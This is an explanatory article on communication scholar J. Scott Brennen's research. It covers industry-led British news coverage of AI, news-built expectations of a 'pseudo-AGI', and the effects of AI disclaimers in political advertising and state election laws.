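# J. Scott Brennen on industry-led news coverage of AI and on AI policy

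## The 2018 study: how industry came to lead British news about AI

J. Scott Brennen, who now publishes as Scott Babwah Brennen, is a communication scholar who works on news coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) and on AI policy. He directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University. In 2018, at Oxford, he led a study of how British news outlets covered AI, and he and his co-authors concluded that companies were leading the debate. He has since written on political advertising made with AI, on the AI laws of US states, and on who should be liable when an AI system causes harm.

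Brennen started out in chemistry. After a degree at Grinnell College, he taught the subject at a high school in northern Mozambique with the US Peace Corps, then took a master's and a doctorate in media and communication at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He told Duke Science & Society, in the interview *Meet Dr. Scott Brennen, the new Senior Policy Associate*, that reading Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* as an undergraduate made him realise he would rather study science than do it. His dissertation was about public communication of experiments to detect dark matter. At Oxford he led research for a programme on misinformation about science, technology and health. He moved to Duke University in late 2020 to work with Matt Perault, later his co-author on much of the policy work. The Tech Policy Press profile *Scott Babwah Brennen* lists his next post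 as head of online expression policy at the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy, followed by the directorship in New York.

### What the researchers counted

The Oxford study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, is a factsheet that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published in December 2018. Brennen wrote it with Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute. Oxford's archive lists its review status as "Reviewed (other)", so it did not go through the usual journal process.

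The three researchers searched six outlets for AI-related phrases and kept 760 articles from January to August 2018. The Telegraph and MailOnline lean right, the Guardian and HuffPost lean left, the BBC is publicly funded and required to be impartial, and the UK edition of Wired is a technology magazine. This range let them compare outlets with different politics, and a specialist title with general ones.

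Then they coded the articles. For news stories, they recorded the news peg, the event that prompted the story, such as a product launch, a new study or a minister's speech. They also listed the people and documents that each article quoted, and sorted these by type. They counted each as one "unique source" per article, however often the article quoted it, so a chief executive quoted in five articles added five to the industry total. They also read the articles for recurring themes, and they based their claims about how outlets portray AI on that reading.

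Nearly 60% of the 419 articles the researchers classed as news had an industry peg. That is about 250 articles, or roughly a third of the full 760. Industry also supplied 33% of unique sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. This was almost twice the academic share of about 17% and six times the government share, which must be between 5 and 6%. The Oxford Internet Institute misreported both figures in its press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). It gave the 60% as a share of all "articles" and reported the 33% of sources as a third of articles "based on industry sources", which a count of sources cannot support. Journalists who worked from the release repeated the error.

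The industry peg includes product launches, company announcements and company initiatives, and the products range from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts, investments and conferences. Stories about a running shoe and a serious laboratory result can both count towards the 60%, so it would be misleading to quote the figure as a measure of news about AI research.

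One businessman takes up a surprising amount of the space. Elon Musk comes up in 88 articles, 12% of the whole collection.

"Industry-led coverage" is news about AI in which companies that make or sell it provide most of the sources and most of the occasions for stories. Brennen and his co-authors explain it partly by the material reporters receive. Press releases supply a half-written story and a quotation. Companies also stage events for the press, such as IBM's 2018 contest between its debating software and human debaters, which give every newsroom a reason to run a story on the same day. When the factsheet appeared, Brennen pointed out that publishers had also been cutting the specialist science and technology reporters who might have been more skeptical.

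### Politics, and the argument about public decisions

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones wrote more about ethical issues such as discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen call this politicisation. That may be a strong word, since the study compared only two titles on each side and any difference might reflect the habits of those four newsrooms. However, the figures below for the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, from later American research, suggest a similar divide.

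Their larger worry is that this sort of coverage, in Brennen's words, "undercuts the role and potential of public action". When a company provides the occasion for a story and its chief executive explains what the product is for, readers meet AI as something businesses sell, and regulators, legislators and voters have little part in the story. The articles portrayed AI as a competent answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and writers seldom asked whether it was the best answer or mentioned that experts disagreed about its effects.

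The argument is plausible, but only half of it has evidence behind it. The study analysed articles but did not survey readers or follow any policy decision, so the step from "the news treats AI as a private commercial matter" to "the public is less able to govern it" is an inference from general ideas about how news sets agendas. Supporting that step would take evidence that people who read more of this coverage see less of a role for government, which a count of news pegs can't provide.

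Brennen's recommendations are modest and don't depend on the inference. He set them out for the trade site Journalism.co.uk, in *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*. He advised reporters to ask how a system works, what makes it AI at all, what it can do now and what remains hypothetical. He also advised them to avoid canned quotes from press releases or other people's articles, and to talk to engineers, social scientists, activists, regulators and politicians as well as executives and spokespeople.

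### How much weight the numbers bear

According to a footnote, the largest category of source overall was "written sources", which include press releases. The abstract's claim that a "plurality" of sources come from industry can therefore be true only if the count is limited to people.

How much that matters depends on what the 33% is a percentage of. If the total includes documents, 33% is the minimum for industry's share, because company press releases are counted as written sources rather than as industry. If the total covers only people, industry speakers are at most about a quarter of everything quoted, because documents outnumber them, and an unknown number of company documents should be added to industry's share. Academics are also undercounted, though less so, since journal articles are documents too. On either reading, reporters quoted almost two people from companies for every academic.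 But the 33% is a poor measure of how much of the material came from industry, and the peg figure is better evidence for the factsheet's title.

The results may also contain coding errors. Content analysts normally have two or more people code the same articles and publish how often they agree, but neither the abstract nor the press release for the Oxford study gives such a figure. This matters less for news pegs, because a product launch is usually easy to recognise. An agreement score would be more useful for the judgement that an article "amplifies self-interested assertions", which depends much more on the coder's own view of AI.

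A more basic objection is that industry pegs are to be expected, since companies build most of the systems and do much of the research. The study also didn't code comparable coverage of another topic, such as cars or medicines, so it has no baseline for judging whether 60% is high.

The authors reply that the presence of companies is "not always a problem". They object to reporters repeating company claims without testing them, on a subject that was becoming a public issue. They also have in mind the years when technology reporters failed to question the growing power of social media platforms. This reply shifts the complaint from how often companies appear to how reporters treat them, but it leaves open whether 60% is unusual.

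*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a second factsheet by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, with Anne Schulz, offers some evidence on whether news coverage simply follows the research. If it does, the most cited researchers should appear in it most. The team took the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, using Google Scholar profiles with university email addresses, and counted their mentions in 114 major news outlets up to September 2019. They found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions. But the 16% of scholars with a company affiliation had 18.3% of the citations and 64.8% of the news mentions.

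So the academic category in the first study was less independent of industry than it looked. But the second result largely reflects a few famous scholars. Twelve of the 300 account for 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of those twelve have strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 had no mentions. The authors' statistical model estimates that scholars with an industry affiliation get about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though they warn that the uncertainty is large. They add that causation may run the other way, since companies like to hire people who are already famous.

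### Promotion or alarm?

Many people in the technology industry would find this baffling, because they complain that journalists try to frighten everybody. Nielsen discusses that complaint in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cites Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about an "AI panic" in which talk of possible human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Computer scientists have also complained to Nielsen in private about coverage of "killer robots".

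The two complaints are more compatible than they sound. Lipton's word was "sensationalised", which can describe a story that exaggerates a cure as well as one that exaggerates a catastrophe. Alarm can also come from industry. Musk was running technology companies when he issued his warnings, so an article that repeats them without checking them is industry-led in Brennen's sense.

The evidence is against the engineers on the narrower question of whether the news is mostly negative. Nielsen points to a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He has a stake in the answer because he co-wrote the 2018 factsheet, but other people wrote the review. Pictures of robots are also less common than their reputation suggests. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and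 colleagues, examined 818 images from AI articles published in six German print titles in 2019 and in 2022–23, and found that the dominant figures were human beings.

Most of the studies in Nielsen's overview predate the boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. For the period since, the most useful comparison comes from Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, which the Oxford study lacked, they also drew 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Two language models labelled the tone of every article. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, against 13 to 15% in the other regions.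 This difference does little to support Lipton and Weiss-Blatt, because North American journalists wrote even more negatively about other subjects, with 41% of the region's comparison articles labelled negative.

The models also supplied keywords for the moral of each story, and Piper and Pearman had people rate the relevance of those keywords in a sample of 100 articles. For the tone labels, they relied on earlier research into the method. Their regions also leave out Britain.

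### Later counts of sources

The closest parallel to the Oxford finding comes from Canada. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, summarised their team's French-language report, *Entraîner l'actualité*, on newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021. Reporters repeatedly relied on the same few computer scientists and entrepreneurs. The name of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, appears nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists rarely appeared.

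Bengio is an awkward case for anyone who sorts sources by affiliation. Dandurand and colleagues, the Canadian team, count him among the experts who promote AI, yet in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in development. They answer that the letter was itself a kind of hype, for "responsible AI". That may be right, but if praise and warning both count as promotion, it is hard to say what a prominent computer scientist could tell a reporter that would be evidence against their thesis.

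For the generative AI period, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) looked at the New York Times from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Comparing this with the 33% from Britain doesn't show that industry's hold had doubled, because the studies used different samples and counted different things. Barakat counted only people, in one American newspaper, and doesn't say how many articles were in the sample, while Brennen's team covered six British outlets and included documents as well. Both counts do put industry ahead of every other group of people.

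The argument about amplification depends on company sources making articles friendlier, but none of these counts shows that they do. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Three graduate students coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They coded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product under discussion. A university researcher talking about her own system counted as having a stake. The reported agreement scores were generally above 0.80, which is high.

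| Who the article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gradient is steep and supports Brennen's reading better than anything in his own data, but it doesn't prove that the sources cause the tone. A reporter writing about a new product will call its maker, and one writing about police surveillance will call someone else, so the choice of story may determine both the sources and the tone. In about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties, costs still dominated because the writers added their own criticism. This happened in 38% of such articles at the New York Times and 7% at the Wall Street Journal. The newspapers also differed overall, with 58% of the Journal's articles stressing benefits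 and half of the Post's stressing costs.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and that disappointment was the more common of the two. Hype was usually limited to a sentence or two attributed to someone from the company concerned. The coverage dated from the year before ChatGPT, when interest in AI had dipped, so the findings are weak evidence about the rush that followed. They do suggest that the press can rely heavily on industry sources without hyping AI.

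Researchers have paid less attention to Britain itself. Leotescu (2026), in *Media Representations of AI*, sorted 60 BBC articles from December 2023 and January 2024 by topic. Research and development was the most common topic, with 23 articles, while regulation had 6. These counts fit the idea of AI as something that laboratories and firms produce and governments react to, but Leotescu did not count the articles' sources or the events that prompted them. The BBC is also the British outlet with the least commercial reason to run company stories.

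João Magalhães and Rik Smit offer a different account of how the coverage helps industry. They studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, and according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more tension and doubt than the usual criticism of AI coverage as hype would suggest. Journalists in all three papers wrote about struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But they also assumed that AI was coming whatever anyone did, and that only its course was undecided. Magalhães argues that this assumption still served the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse the technology. If he is right, a newspaper could diversify its sources as Brennen recommends, print plenty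 of criticism, and still leave its readers expecting the future that the companies had described.

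## How news reports build the expectation that AI can solve nearly any problem

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen also closely read British news reports to explain how newspapers leave readers expecting the future that companies describe. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, an article in *Journalism* that accompanies the 2018 factsheet, they concluded that the reports build the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem".

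People who follow the news may come to expect that some form of AI will solve whatever problem comes up, even if no reporter claims this. One article describes software that will help doctors find cancer, another covers a system for managing renewable energy, and in a third a company promises faster coffee. Each tool does one job, but the stories are all about "AI", so the expectation can build over months of reading them.

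### Why an expectation matters before it comes true

The article draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how shared beliefs about a technology's future influence money, policy and research. According to *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, a study of biomedical publicity, people use promises to "enrol allies and secure resources", so promises are more than a by-product of innovation. If a company announces that its software will soon diagnose disease better than doctors, investors might put money in, students might choose the field, and a health ministry might write a strategy that assumes the software is coming. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, explains that the investment, talent and legitimacy a promise attracts make it more likely to come true. Few of the investors or officials will have tested the software themselves,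 so what they read about it can influence their decisions.

The method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts present the world and whose interests that serves. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) sets out the linguist Norman Fairclough's three-stage version. If the sentence is "AI will transform hospitals", the analyst first describes the wording, noting that "will" expresses certainty and that no decision-maker is mentioned. In the second stage, interpretation, the analyst considers how the sentence got into the article and how readers might understand it. In the third, explanation, the analyst asks why people talk about hospitals this way and who gains from it.

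Critics of the method complain that analysts tend to find what their politics lead them to expect, that the procedure is loose, and that nobody checks the supposed effects. Pérez-Urbina responds to the first two complaints by coding texts sentence by sentence and scoring them, and to the third by making no claims about effects. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen do make such a claim, writing that news media shape expectations about AI in ways that "influence their potential to intervene in the world". Their claim has the same gap as the factsheet's argument about public action, because a close reading of articles can't show that a minister or an investor acted on them.

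### Sources and comparisons

The three authors identify two techniques by which outlets shape expectations: choosing sources and offering comparisons.

Sources matter more in stories about the future than in most others, because a reporter can't look at the thing described. If the forecaster also sells the product, readers get a sales pitch in the form of a prediction. Industry supplied a third of the sources in the 2018 factsheet, so this must have happened often.

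IBM's coffee drone shows that a patent alone can prompt a story of this kind. IBM applied in December 2015 for a patent on a drone that would work out when people wanted a caffeinated drink and fly it to them, and the US patent office granted it on 7 August 2018. Inverse's *IBM Patent Plans to Deliver You Coffee Via Drone* (2018) described the methods in the filing, which included biometric sensors, cameras, electronic calendars and sleep schedules inferred from a phone's alarm clock. A patent protects an idea, and its owner doesn't have to build anything. Yet Inverse's headline presented the patent as a plan, and another headline, *IBM has invented coffee drones*, presented the aim as already achieved.

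The second story was better than its headline. It quoted an independent expert, Ryan Calo, who specialises in drone law at the University of Washington. He said the proposal combined technology that was ready with technology that "clearly is not ready for prime time", and asked why IBM didn't use a cart on the ground. Brennen and his co-authors found this sort of question missing from British coverage. Readers who saw only the headline would still have thought the drone existed. Neither headline comes from the six outlets in the Oxford study, although those outlets covered coffee delivery too.

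Writers on AI in 2018 often compared it to the Industrial Revolution, which implied that the change would be enormous and unstoppable. Writers who use the comparison only to convey size leave out that British workers and legislators fought for decades over factory hours and child labour, and that the outcome depended on who won.

Comparisons with people can make a narrow tool seem general. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of health coverage, takes its title from a Wall Street Journal headline and argues that describing a system as better than a human expert places it "above critique and concern". Calling a program a doctor also leads readers to assume it has a doctor's other skills. It may beat specialists at reading one kind of scan, but a doctor also takes histories, examines patients and notices when something doesn't fit. Reporters can hardly avoid the comparison when a trial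 has tested software against doctors, but they can say which task the trial measured.

### How this differs from artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. In pseudo-AGI, that range comes instead from adding up many separate technologies, each of which may be quite limited.

This makes the expectation hard to disprove. If somebody claims that a particular machine is an AGI, its failure at an ordinary task counts against the claim, but when one tool in a large collection fails, another is always on the way. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more generally that enthusiasm for a technology with vague uses can survive disappointment because its promoters can change the promise, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin has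 much more trouble recovering from failure.

In one respect, pseudo-AGI is also a larger promise than AGI. People already have general intelligence, and they have not solved nearly every problem. A machine that matched them at every intellectual task would still run into shortages of money, conflicts of interest and laws that nobody will change. So the claim that AI can do any task could come true without the claim that it can solve any problem coming true.

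The word "AI" makes it easy to confuse the technology people imagine with the technology they can use. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* criticizes journalists for using the word for both AGI and generative AI, although the two differ greatly. Not all coverage encourages this confusion. The American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures.

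### Pressures in the newsroom

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen also interviewed British technology journalists and editors for *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism* (2020). They organised the interviews using the "hierarchy of influences", a model that sorts the forces acting on news into levels, from the individual reporter through newsroom routines and the employer to outside institutions and society. They found that journalists deal strategically with companies while managing a range of pressures and limitations, but concluded that technology journalism, as people define and practise it, remains "interlaced with the technology industry", which may undercut calls for more independent reporting.

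The pressures named in the title would help explain the coverage of the coffee drone. Reviewers want products before they go on sale, and companies decide who gets them. Traffic targets give reporters a reason to choose stories that are quick to write and likely to attract readers, such as the coffee drone patent. Criticism takes longer to write and may lose the reporter access to the next launch. If these pressures do shape coverage, Brennen's advice to ask harder questions will achieve little unless editors also give reporters time to ask them.

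Svea Eckert, a German technology journalist, has been interviewing colleagues across German newsrooms about the same problem. In *Covering AI*, an interview with the European Science-Media Hub, she describes a tension between the speed of the news cycle and the time it takes to understand the technology, and says that stories of both hype and doom often come from the companies. Her project is still under way, so these are early impressions. In *AI Hype in Journalism*, an editorial for a journal's special issue, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) likewise trace hype to journalism's own norms and labour politics as well as to the industry's rhetoric.

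### From many tools to AGI

In 2018, readers had to piece together the idea of AI as a general problem-solver from many small stories, but technology executives now describe it themselves. Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, a short one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one about ten times as long by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei more like a scientist, but Barkett finds that both deny being prophets while making prophecies, treat the arrival of AGI as part of history's natural course, and concede risks within an optimistic story. Both also make their companies seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses.

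Two essays are limited evidence for a claim about an industry. Pérez-Urbina studied 14 texts by AI executives, published between 2017 and 2025, and found more disagreement. Some executives were enthusiastic about technological fixes and others were critical of them. The two sides moved further apart after the launch of ChatGPT, although enthusiasm rose overall. Executives often acknowledged a risk in order to propose more technology as the remedy.

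AI companies also use comparisons in their marketing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US congressional hearings on AI, cites OpenAI's suggestion that using its model is like chatting with a friend who has "PhD-level intelligence". By 2024, IBM was describing AI agents as able to make decisions and act independently of their users. The study also notes that AGI has no precise definition, and that talk of it as a necessary goal makes the industry's vast demand for data seem unfortunate but necessary.

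Prominent journalists have taken up the term AGI. In March 2025 Ezra Klein of the New York Times told readers that "person after person", from AI laboratories and from government, had been telling him they expected AGI within two to three years. This is an overt example of the first technique, because Klein's only support for the forecast is the people he had been talking to. Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, warned soon afterwards that most people were underestimating what was happening.

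Max Read, a technology critic, objected in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) that AGI has no agreed definition with a measurable threshold. He also argued that journalists who announce its arrival help companies raise money. Yet he likes the idea of AI as the next printing press, and he wants somebody to explain why AI's promises deserve more trust than those of cryptocurrency. A contributor to Nieman Lab compares AGI to climate change, and fears that reporters are neglecting it as they neglected the scientist James Hansen's warning to the US Senate in 1988. Doubt about AGI can look like common sense or denial, depending on whether the comparison is to cryptocurrency or climate change. None of the three comparisons is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

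It remains unclear how much this coverage affects the public. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly than an analysis of articles can. In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, they examined how exposure to AI in news and entertainment is associated with people's estimates of its development. They draw on cultivation theory, which holds that heavy media users gradually adopt the picture of the world that the media present. But an association doesn't show that exposure changes people's expectations, because people who already expect AGI may seek out more news about it.

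### Was the expectation right?

By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove mathematical results that had been open for decades, work through a medical diagnosis and run errands online. The 2018 coverage attributed such work to many separate products. One reading is that the newspapers were largely right. Readers who came away believing that AI would reach into nearly everything had a better idea of 2026 than those who dismissed it all as marketing. The "pseudo" in "pseudo-AGI" also seems wrong now that single systems are general.

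People with something to sell were closer to the truth about the scale of the change than many of their critics, which complicates the view that industry sources mislead readers. But the coverage gave readers poor reasons to expect such a change. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, during the months that the Oxford study covered, and readers could not have learned from a story about a coffee drone why that line of research mattered.

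The other reading is that Brennen was criticizing reporters for going beyond the evidence at the time and presenting choices as already made, rather than predicting that AI would fail. He told Journalism.co.uk in 2018, in *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, that AI's massive influence "may very well be the case", but complained that outlets didn't do justice to the debate about "if and how" it would come. Even if a model diagnoses well, for example, people still have to decide whether a patient may refuse it and whether a hospital should spend the money on nurses instead.

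The second reading fits Brennen's words better. It also makes the criticism harder to test, because AI's later successes can't count against it. A fair test would be to list what each of the 2018 articles claimed a system could already do and check those claims against what the system did that year. The "if" question in Brennen's remark has mostly been answered in the industry's favour, but much of the "how" question is still open.

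According to the sociology of expectations, promises can attract the money and talent that help to fulfil them. If so, AI has succeeded partly because people believed in it, and its success is not an independent test of whether that belief was justified. It is unclear how much British newspapers contributed. The investors who paid for the large models had better access to the companies than any MailOnline reader, and may not have needed newspapers to persuade them.

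## AI in political advertising: the risks, the rules and the effect of disclaimers

Before the 2024 US election, most predictions about AI in politics were grim. Commentators expected campaigns to show voters large numbers of convincing fakes, and state legislators began writing rules to prevent this. Brennen examined these predictions with Matt Perault, who was then director of the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina. Perault had earlier worked on public policy at Facebook and later became head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

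At that point there were few AI-made political ads to study, so for *The new political ad machine*, Brennen and Perault (2024) drew on research about ordinary political ads, online misinformation and bias in AI models. Perault and Brennen (2023) had already summarised the argument in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They thought commentators had overstated some dangers and understated others.

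### Four feared harms

Three of the four harms they consider involve deception. Generative AI makes doctored material cheap to produce, so campaigns might put out far more of it. The fakes might look more realistic or seem to come from a source voters trust. Campaigns might also tailor deceptive ads to small groups, such as retired farmers or students.

Deceptive political ads matter most if they change people's minds, and Brennen and Perault found little evidence that they do. In the research they reviewed, neither political ads nor single pieces of online misinformation persuaded people much, and they saw little reason to think AI would change that. Ads probably do more to get existing supporters to vote or give money.

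This addresses the worry about realism better than the worry about volume. A finding about single pieces of misinformation doesn't show what happens when a voter sees hundreds. An ad that changes no one's mind can also decide a close race by keeping some people at home.

The fourth harm, bias, can be unintentional. AI models can reproduce racial, gender and national stereotypes, so a campaign that asks for a picture of a criminal may get a stereotyped image and broadcast it. The evidence for this came from research on AI models in general, not on political ads.

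Brennen and Perault also thought people were paying too little attention to small, "down-ballot" races, such as those for county commissions. Voters know less about the candidates than in a presidential race, and fewer reporters and officials are watching. There is also less advertising to compete with, so a fake might be most of what a voter ever sees about a candidate.

### Rules for harms instead of tools

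Legislators had mostly proposed watermarks (signals embedded in AI-made content), disclaimers on political ads, and bans on deceptive AI content. Brennen and Perault doubted the value of watermarks and disclaimers because research on older political disclaimers suggested that neither would do much to reduce the risks. They also objected to singling out AI at all, arguing that a deceptive picture does the same damage whether someone made it with an AI model or with Photoshop.

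They made ten recommendations instead. Five deal with harms to elections:

- Congress and the states should outlaw voter suppression, which the authors say no federal law prohibits.
- Governments should give law enforcement more money to apply existing civil rights law.
- State and local governments should "flood the zone" with accurate information in local races.
- Governments should fund digital literacy programmes.
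- The Federal Election Commission should advise advertisers on finding and reducing bias.

The other five are ways to learn more. Governments would fund studies of AI ads and of the remedies for them, run policies as experiments, and compare different rules on liability. They would also publish archives of political ads from every medium, and the commission would require campaigns to report what their vendors spend on advertising.

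The first group has a gap. A law against voter suppression would cover a fake message that gives the wrong polling date, but it wouldn't obviously cover a fake video of a candidate admitting to a bribe. Against such videos, the recommendations rely mainly on accurate information and better-prepared viewers. Whether that is enough depends on how far the authors are right that these videos rarely persuade people.

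### The disclaimer experiment

By 2024 Brennen was at New York University, where he tested disclaimers with Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid for their report, *In Disclaimers We Trust*. More than 1,000 people took part, according to the Washington Post story reposted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

Brennen explained the study's design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two online ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real states and districts. Some ads seemed to come from a Republican, some from a Democrat, and some from a candidate with no clear party. The ads carried the label required by Michigan, the label required by Florida, or no label. Participants then rated how appealing and trustworthy the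 candidates were and how accurate the ad was, and said whether they would share, like or flag it.

The labels hurt the candidates who used AI, but Brennen called the effects "pretty small" and thought one reason was that many viewers hadn't noticed the label. People marked down candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not candidates from the other party. The team had predicted the opposite. Brennen's explanation is that people already rated the other party's candidates so low that the ratings couldn't fall further. This is plausible, but he came up with it after seeing the results.

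The most surprising result came from attack ads. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no disclaimer. Adding one significantly lowered the attacker's ratings but didn't change the target's, so it did not measurably help the person legislators presumably wanted to protect.

The wording of the labels also mattered. Michigan's label states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that never occurred, but doesn't mention AI. Florida's label names generative AI and leaves out "manipulated". Viewers who saw the Michigan label tended to guess that someone had used ordinary video editing. Brennen suspects that the word "manipulated" conveys a lot, but the two labels differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate that word's effect.

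These results give a campaign good reason not to disclose its use of AI. An honest label reduces goodwill among the campaign's own supporters, whose votes and donations ads influence most, while omitting the label does no harm unless somebody can show that the campaign used AI. If the rule covers only deceptive ads, the lost goodwill at least discourages deception. But participants liked that approach least, even though most states with rules had chosen it. They preferred labels on every use of AI, which would also penalise a campaign that used AI to fill in a background.

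A later study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants supports this worry. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the researchers made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral race, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, and viewers reported more mistrust even if the ad contained no AI. Larger type reduced trust further, while many viewers missed the smaller type, so a campaign that has to label an ad will want the smallest print the law allows. Consultants have an interest in lighter rules, but the finding is consistent with Brennen's.

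Neither experiment shows what disclaimers do in a real election. Viewers did not know the candidates, and the researchers measured impressions rather than votes. People have firmer opinions of a sitting senator, and they may stop reacting to labels after seeing many of them. Brennen's design also linked each attack ad to a rival candidate. Outside groups pay for many real attack ads, and voters who distrust an unfamiliar group may not blame the candidate it is helping.

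Experiments on other kinds of content suggest that a label can make people suspicious without making the message less effective. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about four policy proposals were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a human label or no label. If political ads work the same way, campaigns that use disclaimers will lose some trust, but their ads will keep most of their persuasive effect. Kuckuk (2025), who presented the evidence to Vermont's legislature for the National Conference of State Legislatures, listed Brennen's study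 and concluded that the research "isn't clear that disclosure labels work".

### Seventy-one examples

Brennen next studied how campaigns had used AI in 2024. Two New York University centres, his own and the Center for Social Media and Politics, worked with the consultants' association to build an archive. They asked consultants to send in their AI material but got very little, perhaps because consultants knew that voters disliked it. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the data they had downloaded to search by computer didn't include the AI labels.

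In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report finding 71 examples of AI use in elections. Many were already famous, such as the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Others came from further down the ballot, including county campaigns that had disclosed their use of digital tools and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model. Three other trackers had also found fewer than 100 examples each. A team at Purdue University had found just under 500, in a count that included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017.

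The three authors accept that the worst predictions didn't come true and that they saw no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the general election. But they don't conclude from this that AI hardly mattered. The 71 examples are only what a few assistants could find in libraries that nobody can search properly, so the count is a poor guide to how many existed. The authors propose that platforms add a yes-or-no column for AI to the spreadsheets that researchers download. This would take little work, because platforms already collect the information from some advertisers.

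Others found the same election reassuring. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact judged that AI "did not play an outsized role" in spreading misinformation, and that people trying to mislead voters still relied largely on older methods such as staged or misrepresented images. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* attributes some of the alarm to self-serving claims by industry, academics and experts, which is close to Brennen's complaint about AI news. It also warns that the alarm itself could reduce trust in democracy and lead to poor policy.

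AI in paid political advertising is less worrying than the archive's authors suggest. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. Even if it missed nine-tenths of the spending, the total would be less than $500,000, which is trivial by the standards of American campaigns. If ads rarely change minds, as Brennen and Perault argued, even many undetected fakes would probably have changed few votes. The missing data matters more for unpaid posts and for local races, where Brennen expected the greatest effects.

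### State laws and the courts

The R Street Institute counted 20 states with laws on AI in election messages at the 2024 election, 18 of which required disclosure. By June 2026 the total was 31. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, says disclosure was enough to comply in 28 of those states, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain election deepfakes (fabricated media that show people saying or doing things they never did) even with a warning.

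The states that require disclaimers include California, Florida, Louisiana, Michigan, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oregon. Colorado and Washington do too, and also require the label in the content's metadata, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). This is broadly similar to what Brennen and his colleagues asked platforms to do. Georgia, Kansas and Missouri do not require disclaimers.

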